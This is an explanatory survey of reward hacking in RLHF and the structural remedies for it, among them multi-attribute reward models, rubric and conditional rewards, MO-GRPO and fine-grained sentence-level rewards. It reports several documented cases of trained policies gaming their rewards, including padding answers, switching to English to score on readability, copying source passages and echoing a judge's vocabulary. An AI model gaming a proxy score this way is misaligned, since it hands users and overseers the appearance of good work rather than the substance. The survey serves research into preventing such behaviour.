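# Structural changes to RLHF against reward hacking: rubrics, multi-criteria rewards and feedback granularity

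## Reward hacking and the single reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when people can recognise a good answer but cannot write a formula for one. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward that training maximises. The language model being trained is called the policy. The learned score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality people want.

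Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the intended quality stagnates or falls. For example, a policy's answers may grow longer and score higher without becoming more informative. Developers can limit how strongly training optimizes the score, or they can change the score itself. Structural changes to RLHF take the second approach, modifying an ordinary pipeline that gives each answer a single number.

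### From preference pairs to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the standard RLHF pipeline. A team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers to get a starting policy.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. On these pairs the team trained a reward model: a language model with its last layer removed, so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y instead of more text. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to people's choices:

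P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

If two answers have equal rewards, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If answer A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. This loss is small when the preferred answer's reward is clearly higher and large when the reward model ranks the pair wrongly. Adding 5 to every reward would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between rewards. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing without the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

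A comparison carries little information. Its label records which answer won but not why, and the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, they collected something closer to reasons by having contractors mark eleven yes-or-no items for each output, including whether it made up facts and whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction. But the reward model's loss contains only the rankings.

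In the last step the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves skills from pretraining, the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

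where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability for the same answer, and β sets the strength of the charge. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was, the logarithm is 2.3 and the answer forfeits 2.3β of reward. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that he revised in September 2026, finds the penalty in most current RLHF implementations. It is not universal. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it when training on mathematical problems whose answers a rule-based program can check.

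### Groups of answers, and language models as judges

PPO relies on a further network that estimates how much reward to expect, so that training can tell a better-than-expected answer from a worse one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets this baseline more cheaply. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and each answer i receives an advantage:

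Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers and added the KL term, with a coefficient of 0.04, to the training loss instead of subtracting it from each reward.

The division matters for reward hacking because it can turn small reward differences into the same advantages as large ones. If four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give the same advantages. When a group is tied on everything important, a trivial difference, such as a tiny bonus for length, can therefore supply the entire training signal for that prompt.

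Instead of training a reward model on preferences, developers can prompt a general-purpose language model, called a judge, to grade answers. A judge costs less than a team of contractors and can apply written instructions, which makes rubric rewards practical. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from the natural language processing group at Fudan University, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy trained this way maximises one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and stylistic biases.

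*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which automated revision changed the prompt but not the model's weights. One revision raised the pass rate on a judge's check of the system's stated rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not change.

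Someone who saw only the first pair of numbers would have reported a large success, so researchers usually also score trained policies with a reference judge, which is a stronger judge or a panel of judges not used in training. The reference judge can also be wrong, and this check misses any exploit that fools both it and the training judge.

### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of reward hacking, made on GPT-3-generation models. The researchers wanted to track true quality throughout training, but collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those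 labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and then checked the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Both produced the same overall shape: the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

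best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes how well the proxy guides early improvement, and b describes how quickly its errors outweigh that improvement. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b). At d = a/b, the gold score is back at its starting value. The team chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores.

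The experiment also tested the KL penalty. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without it. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be sensitive to their training settings. The experiment as a whole is also limited because the gold model was itself a learned reward model, so any flaw it shared with the proxies counted as quality.

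Later work has found the pattern well beyond that setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted the policies' win rates as judged by GPT-4. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

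Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design to find how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theory the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M, so collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the safe KL divergence by about 2.3, whether one starts from a thousand or a million. The measured peaks closely fitted the predicted dependence on M. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and the result has yet to be tested with human labels or actual policy training. If it carries over, collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a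 slow way to reduce reward hacking.

This decline is not inevitable for every proxy. Wahi gives the counterexample of a proxy that equals true quality plus a constant. It scores every answer wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so selecting for it does no harm. The harm depends on whether optimisation selects for the proxy's errors.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

Why should the errors of a learned reward lie there so often? Wang and colleagues propose an answer, the proxy compression hypothesis. Let z stand for all the features of an answer that people care about, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The true objective depends on all of z. The evaluator, whether a reward model, a judge or a program that checks answers, produces only

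e(x, y) = C(z; x, y)

where C is a compression operator. In words, the score e is what is left of many qualities after the evaluator has squeezed them into one number. Different combinations of qualities can come out as the same number, and answers that share a score form an equivalence class. A valid proof and a fabricated one may belong to the same class if the evaluator cannot tell them apart.

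Compression is the first of three forces in the account. The second is optimisation amplification, in which training pressure shifts the policy towards whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce, and padding an answer is usually easier than getting it right. The third is co-adaptation. When developers revise the evaluator and train again, the policy and evaluator can end up sharing blind spots instead of losing them.

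This is a hypothesis, and in places Wang and colleagues state it too strongly, as when they call reward hacking the inevitable consequence of optimising under an information bottleneck. Wahi seems right to object that a single number can preserve the correct ordering of answers for a particular task. Compression does damage when it drops or misweights something that the policy can exploit. The hypothesis gives a common explanation for many known failures, but a successful prediction would be stronger support. A direct test would hold the policy, the data and the amount of optimisation fixed and vary only what information the evaluator discards. Experiments that compare a single-score reward with a divided one come closest to this.

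### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks how many days February had in 1900. The right answer is 28, since century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. One response says this in 10 words. Another gives a well-organised, 200-word history of the calendar and concludes that there were 29.

Imagine that the reward model has come to behave like this formula, with invented weights:

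r = 1.0 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 0.8 × (length in hundreds of words)

Such weights could arise unintentionally. Wang and colleagues note that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The short, correct answer scores 1.0 + 0.08 = 1.08, while the long, wrong one scores 0 + 1.6 = 1.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this lead of 0.52 predicts that people would choose the wrong answer 63% of the time. A wrong answer of 135 words would score 1.08, which puts it in the same equivalence class as the correct one.

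If a KL penalty is added and these are the only two possible answers, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the starting model gives the right answer 80% of the time, training with β = 0.1 raises the probability of the wrong answer from 20% to 98%. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.5, it rises only to 41%. No value of β brings it below 20%, because the penalty only limits how far the policy follows a reward that favours the wrong answer. If the weight on length is set to zero, the probability of the wrong answer falls to 3% with β = 0.5.

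The KL penalty, early stopping and drawing fewer samples in best-of-n all limit optimisation without changing the reward. They are easy to apply and don't require knowing what is wrong with the reward, and developers often combine them with a better reward. But they limit useful learning as well as harmful learning.

Structural changes target the ranking itself, and four kinds have received the most attention. A multi-attribute reward model scores general qualities such as correctness and brevity separately, so that a failure on one stays visible. Finer-grained feedback rewards individual sentences or reasoning steps, so that the penalty can apply to the sentence containing "29". Methods that remove spurious features train the reward model so that its score no longer depends on length, formatting or other properties that accompany high ratings but do not improve the answer. Rubric rewards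 replace the overall impression with a written list of weighted criteria, which here might include "gives the answer as 28", and a judge marks each one as met or not met.

Dividing the score does not entirely remove the need for a single number. GRPO, for example, still needs a reward for each answer that it can compare with the others, so whoever scores several qualities must also choose an aggregation rule to combine them. A plain weighted sum allows compensation, so the long answer could fail on correctness and make up the lost points by explaining the leap-year rule clearly and setting it out well. No rule can account for a quality that nobody thought to score, and theorems on omitted qualities make this limit precise.

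## Multi-attribute reward models: ArmoRM and the problem of combining scores

A multi-attribute reward model scores qualities separately, but a poor rule for combining the scores can bring back the weaknesses that separation was meant to remove. An early model of this kind is ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*.

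### How ArmoRM scores an answer

ArmoRM learns directly from raters' scores rather than from preference pairs, which don't record how much better one answer is than another. If raters score one pair of answers 1 and 5 and another pair 2 and 3, converting the scores into preferences gives both pairs the same label.

*HelpSteer* (2023), one of ArmoRM's sources, contains about 37,000 answers that contractors rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each level of the rating scale has a written definition. In its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), an answer earns a 4 for correctness only if it is complete and contains nothing false or misleading, while a 2 means it mixes correct and incorrect information. *UltraFeedback* (2023) is larger, with about 240,000 answers, but its ratings come from GPT-4 instead of people. GPT-4 scored each answer for instruction following,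 truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also gave it an overall score.

The ArmoRM team combined eight datasets with 19 attributes between them and rescaled every rating to a range of 0 to 1. They kept HelpSteer's helpfulness attribute separate from UltraFeedback's because the two sets of raters had followed different instructions. Most answers had ratings for only a few of the 19 attributes, and the team ignored the missing ones during training.

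ArmoRM starts from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama-3 8B. This model turns a prompt x and an answer y into a feature vector f(x, y), a list of numbers that represents the text. The team left the model unchanged and added a linear layer with one set of weights wᵢ for each attribute:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · f(x, y)

Training minimised the squared difference between these predictions and the actual ratings.

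A second component, the gating network, sets how much each attribute counts for a given prompt. Safety, for example, should matter much more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer than when it asks for help with algebra. The gate is a small neural network that takes the prompt's features and outputs 19 nonnegative weights gᵢ(x) that sum to 1. The team trained it on ten datasets of preference pairs while holding the rest of the model fixed.

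Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights cannot cancel a bias that the scores share. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the predicted HelpSteer verbosity score from each one:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score r′ᵢ had no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback's answers. The final reward is the weighted sum R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) · r′ᵢ(x, y). The correction is guaranteed only for the answers used to calculate it. A policy in training soon writes different answers, and the correlation can return on those.

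### Results on benchmarks

RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two existing answers the higher score. In 2024 ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the Llama-3 8B Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, scored 84.2, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM's largest gains over the Bradley-Terry model were in difficult chat comparisons (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), but it did slightly worse on ordinary chat.

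These figures don't isolate the benefit of scoring attributes separately, because ArmoRM's added layers also learned from about 585,000 rated answers and a million preference pairs. *UltraFeedback* offers a closer comparison. Adding other open datasets to its training data improved a reward model's accuracy by 3.1 percentage points with UltraFeedback's overall scores and by 4.2 with its detailed ones, so the detailed scores added about one point.

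Wang, Xiong and colleagues showed that ArmoRM ranked existing answers well, but they did not train a policy against it. Ranking existing answers is easier than staying accurate when training pushes a policy toward answers that ArmoRM ranks wrongly.

### Separate scores under optimisation

Researchers give two reasons to expect separate scores to resist reward hacking. Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that if developers can see, for example, that 60% of an answer's score comes from its length, they can remove that part of the score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that a policy trained on several scores has to improve on all of them and can't succeed by maximising helpfulness alone.

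The first argument is sound as long as somebody looks. The second does not follow if the scores are simply added up. ArmoRM's gate depends only on the prompt, so its weights are the same for every answer to that prompt. Every attribute score is also a linear function of the same features, so the whole calculation reduces to

R(x, y) = v(x) · f(x, y), where v(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) · (wᵢ − λᵢ · w_verbosity)

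For any one prompt, ArmoRM ranks answers as an ordinary single-score model with weights v(x) would. The attributes may improve the weights, and they make the weights easier to inspect, but a policy can still make up for a factual error with good style.

Zhang and colleagues tested attribute scores under optimisation. Their model, SMORM, has two outputs that share the same features. One is a single score s, trained on preference pairs, and the other predicts attribute ratings. Training minimises the sum of the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the first output and the squared error of the second.

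In the main experiment, the team built reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They then used PPO and best-of-n sampling to optimise policies on prompts from a different dataset than the reward models' training data, and measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Best-of-n sampling went up to n = 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5.

The team first trained a single-score model and an attribute model separately and combined their outputs. With PPO, the gold score rose steadily, but with best-of-n the combination did worse than the single-score model alone, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the attribute scores. SMORM beat both in each setting. In a further PPO test, on prompts from the reward model's training distribution, the ordinary reward model produced the familiar rise and fall in gold score, while with SMORM the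 score kept rising until training ended.

But SMORM did about as well when the researchers ignored its attribute scores and optimised only the single score. Training on the attribute ratings had evidently improved the features that both outputs share. This is a good reason to train reward models on such ratings, but it is little evidence that several scores are harder to exploit than one, since the policy was optimised against only one.

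Zhang and colleagues explain the result with a theorem. Let s be the single score. Under certain assumptions, including that attribute ratings and preferences tend to agree, the average predicted rating is at least c·s − ε for constants c and ε, so a high single score implies a minimum predicted rating. But the guarantee covers only predicted ratings, so an answer that the attribute predictor wrongly rates highly also satisfies it.

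The benefit may also depend on the size of the reward model. When the team replaced Gemma with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and used unfamiliar prompts, even the ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking, although SMORM still got higher gold scores.

Joint training improved both outputs on benchmarks. A Gemma model trained only on UltraFeedback's attribute ratings scored 50.6 on RewardBench when the researchers averaged its predictions, about what guessing would achieve. Joint training raised this to 63.6 and the single-score output from 68.2 to 72.8. A larger SMORM matched ArmoRM on RewardBench's four main categories with about a sixteenth of the training data.

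Gains like these do not reliably produce better policies. In the same comparison, GRM, a competing reward model that also learns to generate text, beat the ordinary reward model on RewardBench by two to three points. But when the team used PPO to train policies against GRM on familiar prompts, the policies improved quickly and then declined.

### Weighted sums and diminishing returns

The simplest way to combine attributes is a weighted sum:

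R(x, y) = Σ wₖ · rₖ(x, y)

When the scores come from Bradley-Terry models, a weighted sum gives too much credit for extreme strength in one attribute. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One answer has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on each. Another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds, so relative to the reference the first answer scores 2.20 + 2.20 and the second scores −0.20 + 4.60. With equal weights, both total 4.4, so an answer that is strong on both attributes scores no higher than one that will probably lose to the reference on the first.

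The team's alternative compares each score with that of a reference answer and passes the difference through a log-sigmoid function before adding:

u(x, y) = Σ log σ(rₖ(x, y) − rₖ(x, reference))

The formula follows from a probabilistic definition of the goal. An answer is good on an attribute if people would prefer it to the reference on that attribute, and σ(rₖ − reference) is the probability that it is good on attribute k. If the judgments on different attributes are independent for a given answer, the product of these probabilities is the probability that it is good on all of them. Adding their logarithms is equivalent to multiplying them. The balanced answer now has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 probability of being good on both attributes, against 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for the uneven one. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8, all else being equal.

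The transformation also gives diminishing returns. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Few people would notice the difference, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably. With raw scores and the same KL penalty, training favours the second answer by a factor of 10. After the transformation, the factor is 1.01. A policy therefore gains little by pushing an already high score higher, which is where reward models are most likely to be wrong.

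Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness alone, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's answers to each prompt. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that". The transformed rewards led to better policies at every KL divergence they measured, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. The policies also used two known shortcuts less often: formatting answers as lists and telling the user to consult a professional.

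The advantage held when the team combined the two rewards, even against the best-performing weighted sum. The combined rewards did better even at low KL divergence, where there was little reward hacking to prevent, and the team attributes this to the penalty on answers with uneven scores. The gap widened at high KL divergence, as policies trained on raw scores deteriorated. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the training rewards, so it may have missed errors they had in common.

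Applying the log-sigmoid with one fixed reference value for all prompts did worse than leaving the scores unchanged. With only one attribute, the transformation never changes which of two answers to a prompt scores higher. If the reward model scores a long, wrong answer above a correct one, that answer still scores higher after the transformation, but by a smaller margin once both answers are above the reference.

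### Thresholds for each score

Another approach is to stop increasing a score once it ceases to be useful. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024; first released in 2023) studies rewards that combine several simpler ones. Each component tracks answer quality up to some value θₖ, and raising it further makes the answers worse.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used the method as a baseline, describes how to apply it. The researchers first trained policies without a KL penalty and plotted the gold score against the proxy reward to find θ. They then trained a policy to stay as close as possible to the starting model while bringing the reward to that value. In general form, the policy maximises

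−KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σ λₖ · (average rₖ − θₖ)

where the λₖ are Lagrange multipliers, weights that change during training. If the average score is below its threshold, λₖ rises and the policy has more reason to improve that attribute. If the average is above it, λₖ falls.

The changing weights are essential. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for a similar formula that fixing the multipliers turns the thresholds into a constant with no effect on the policy, leaving an ordinary weighted sum.

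Constraints can also set a minimum to protect an attribute from neglect, unlike Moskovitz and colleagues' thresholds, which guard against pursuing it too far. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a version that combines some scores in a weighted sum and requires others to meet a minimum. The multipliers can't go below zero, so a requirement eventually stops affecting training if the policy comfortably meets it.

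Moskovitz and colleagues report better evaluation performance with their method, but the thresholds are hard to find. Finding them requires a more trustworthy measure of quality, and because they depend on how the component scores correlate, finding each one separately may give the wrong values. The team also developed a way to search for the thresholds during a single training run. Because the thresholds apply to averages, a policy can meet even a well-chosen one by scoring far too high on some prompts and too low on others.

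### Normalising each score separately

GRPO creates a further problem because it compares answers within a group. Attributes often have different scales, and the one that varies most within the group can dominate the sum. Take four answers to the earlier question about February 1900. Two give the right answer, 28, and two say 29. The reward adds 1 point for correctness to a presentation score from 0 to 10:

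| Answer | Correctness | Presentation | Sum | GRPO advantage | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (28 days) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| B (28 days) | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.28 | +0.55 |
| C (29 days) | 0 | 6 | 6 | +0.28 | −0.55 |
| D (29 days) | 0 | 8 | 8 | +1.39 | +0.34 |

The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 2.24 for presentation. Ordinary GRPO adds the scores first and normalises the total, so it makes both wrong answers more probable and both right answers less probable. Separate normalisation subtracts the group's mean from each attribute and divides by that attribute's own standard deviation before adding:

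Aᵢ = Σₖ (rₖ,ᵢ − mean of rₖ) / standard deviation of rₖ

Answer B, which is correct and moderately well presented, now comes first, but D still beats A because its excellent presentation makes up for its error. Normalising the attributes separately gives them the same influence, but a high score on one can still make up for a low score on the other. It does make the weights easier to set. Doubling the weight on correctness after normalisation gives both correct answers a positive advantage and both wrong ones a negative one, whereas doubling it in the original sum would still leave D in first place.

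Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed this method in *MO-GRPO* specifically to prevent reward hacking. They show that, with large groups and uncorrelated attributes, the correlation between an attribute and the GRPO advantage is the attribute's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed attributes. For two attributes with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Under MO-GRPO, both are 0.71.

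The team trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to write simple English instead of Japanese, which avoided difficult Japanese words. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A GPT-4o-mini judge not used in training preferred its output to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO policy's translations were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO and 14.7% for the starting model.

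Other fixes worked nearly as well. When the researchers penalised output in the wrong language, the share of non-Chinese translations fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. Rescaling the rewards with fixed, pre-estimated means and standard deviations also prevented the exploit in the Japanese experiment, which suggests that the reward scales caused much of the problem. MO-GRPO adjusts these scales automatically, which helps when nobody has anticipated the exploit.

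MO-GRPO can also avoid reward hacking by learning very little. In an instruction-following test, Ichihara and colleagues paired a reward model that scores long answers higher with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO improved the first score at the expense of the second, while MO-GRPO barely changed either. They regard this as the right outcome when two equally important rewards conflict. They acknowledge that giving rewards equal influence is a poor choice when one attribute matters more, as safety may matter more than style, or when one reward model is less reliable.

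Unreliable rewards are especially risky here because GRPO now tends to magnify small differences in every attribute. Noise in one score can have as much influence as a real difference in correctness.

### A clearer signal, and conditional rewards

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed nearly the same procedure at NVIDIA for a different purpose, to get a clearer training signal. Suppose a group contains two answers scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer fails both. GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the other answer passes one or both. Normalising each reward separately makes the advantages twice as large when it passes both. GDPO then normalises the summed advantages across the training batch, which keeps them from growing as developers add rewards.

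On a tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The simpler change of removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO failed because the model never learned the required format.

The team's mathematics experiments show why a clearer signal is not enough to prevent reward hacking. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to obtain. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the share of overlong responses fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO. Accuracy also fell, from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit.

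What worked better was to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

length reward = 1 if the response is within the limit and correct, otherwise 0

A wrong response now receives no reward, even if it is short. With this change, GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, above the starting model, and 12.3% of its responses were too long. GRPO scored 53.3%, with 29.2% too long. Liu and colleagues describe conditional rewards as a remedy for reward hacking. ProRubric, a later rubric method, similarly keeps easy criteria from offsetting critical ones. In the GDPO and GRPO experiments, a program could check the final answer against a known solution. If a learned model scored correctness instead, a policy that exploited its errors would receive both the correctness and length rewards.

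## Fine-Grained RLHF: rewards for sentences and error types

A low correctness score shows that an answer contains a mistake but not where the mistake is. When training makes that answer less probable, it also makes the sound sentences in it less probable. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this with Fine-Grained RLHF. The method uses a separate reward model for each type of error, and most of these models score parts of an answer instead of the whole.

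### What the annotators marked

The team used a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, each paired with Wikipedia passages containing the relevant information. They fine-tuned T5-large, a small model by today's standards, on 1,000 human-written answers, then sampled its answers to 2,853 further training questions. Workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, and any facts that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also judged whether each answer as a whole left out information.

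Two workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they usually agreed on whether a piece of text contained one. They agreed on 83% of sub-sentences (pieces that end at a comma or semicolon) for irrelevance and on 92% of sentences for factual errors. The team therefore had the irrelevance model score sub-sentences, the factual model score sentences, and the completeness model score the whole answer.

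Marking errors took about six minutes per question. Comparing four answers to a question, as ordinary RLHF would require, took about as long. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

### The combined reward

The irrelevance and factual models output +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for a segment with one. The completeness model outputs a number and learns from pairs of answers, like an ordinary reward model. The reward at token t is

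rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t ends segment j of model k] · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log( π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) )

The bracketed term is 1 at the last token of a segment and 0 elsewhere, so each score applies only at the end of its segment. The rest is the usual KL penalty, applied at each token. In the main experiment, the weights wₖ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

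These rewards add up over the answer, so good sentences can offset a bad one. Suppose the long answer about February 1900 contains nine true sentences of calendar history, each a single irrelevant sub-sentence, and a tenth stating that the month had 29 days. Each history sentence gets 0.5 for being true and loses 0.3 for being irrelevant, a net reward of 0.2. The false sentence gets 0.3 for being relevant and loses 0.5 for being false, a net reward of −0.2. The total is 1.6, while the short, correct answer gets only 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward, leaving aside completeness and the KL penalty.

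The reward now gives a clear signal to change "29" to "28", which would raise the long answer's total to 2.6. But it also favors keeping the history. If each history sentence contained two irrelevant sub-sentences, it would earn −0.1 and padding would lower the total, so the effect of padding depends partly on where the policy puts its commas.

### Detoxification

The first experiment had only one type of error, toxicity, so it tested the effect of rewarding smaller units of text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They calculated rewards with Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector that scores text from 0 to 1. The baseline policy received a reward of 1 − Perspective(y) at the end of its output y. The fine-grained policy received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score of the text before that sentence minus the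 score with the sentence included.

The team sampled four outputs per prompt and recorded the most toxic:

| Policy | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity (lower means more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| RLHF, one reward per output | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| RLHF, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. The two runs were tuned separately and used different KL penalties, 0.3 for the baseline and 0.1 for the fine-grained policy. A stronger penalty led to higher toxicity in these experiments, so the difference in penalties may explain part of the gap. The fine-grained policy stayed more fluent than the baseline even with its weaker penalty.

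The sentence rewards favored the same outputs as a whole-output reward. Each was based on how much a sentence changed the detector's score, and these changes add up to the difference between the first and last scores. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 give changes of 0.3 and −0.1, which total 0.2. Before any discounting, the total reward is therefore the same as the whole-output reward, apart from a constant. Training was faster because the rewards showed which sentence had raised the score. But toxic text that Perspective wrongly scores as harmless earns the same total either way, and the evaluation would have missed it too because it also relied on Perspective.

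### Long-form question answering

In the second experiment, the team compared Fine-Grained RLHF with the fine-tuned starting model and with ordinary RLHF trained on preferences from the same workers. Workers checked answers to 200 test questions. Fine-Grained RLHF made fewer factual errors than either baseline. Its answers were more complete than those of ordinary RLHF in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%; the rest were ties.

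Ordinary RLHF also reduced factual errors, but it produced more irrelevant and repetitive text than the starting model. Fine-Grained RLHF produced only slightly less of this text than the starting model. Workers judging overall quality preferred Fine-Grained RLHF on 61 of 200 questions (30.5%) and ordinary RLHF on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The clearest evidence on reward hacking comes from runs in which Wu and colleagues removed one reward model at a time. Without the relevance model, answers became 76% longer as the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. The completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74, while Rouge, a measure of word overlap with human-written answers, fell from 44.3 to 38.5. Without the factual model, the policy gave short, direct answers that scored well on relevance but often contained invented facts.

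The separate rewards thus counterbalanced one another, but only at suitable weights. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 increased average answer length by 46% and raised the share of sentences accepted by the factual model from 76% to 86%. The higher acceptance rate may overstate the gain in accuracy. The factual model often misjudged sentences that paraphrased the passages, so copying was a safer way to earn its reward.

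### Smaller units or separate error types?

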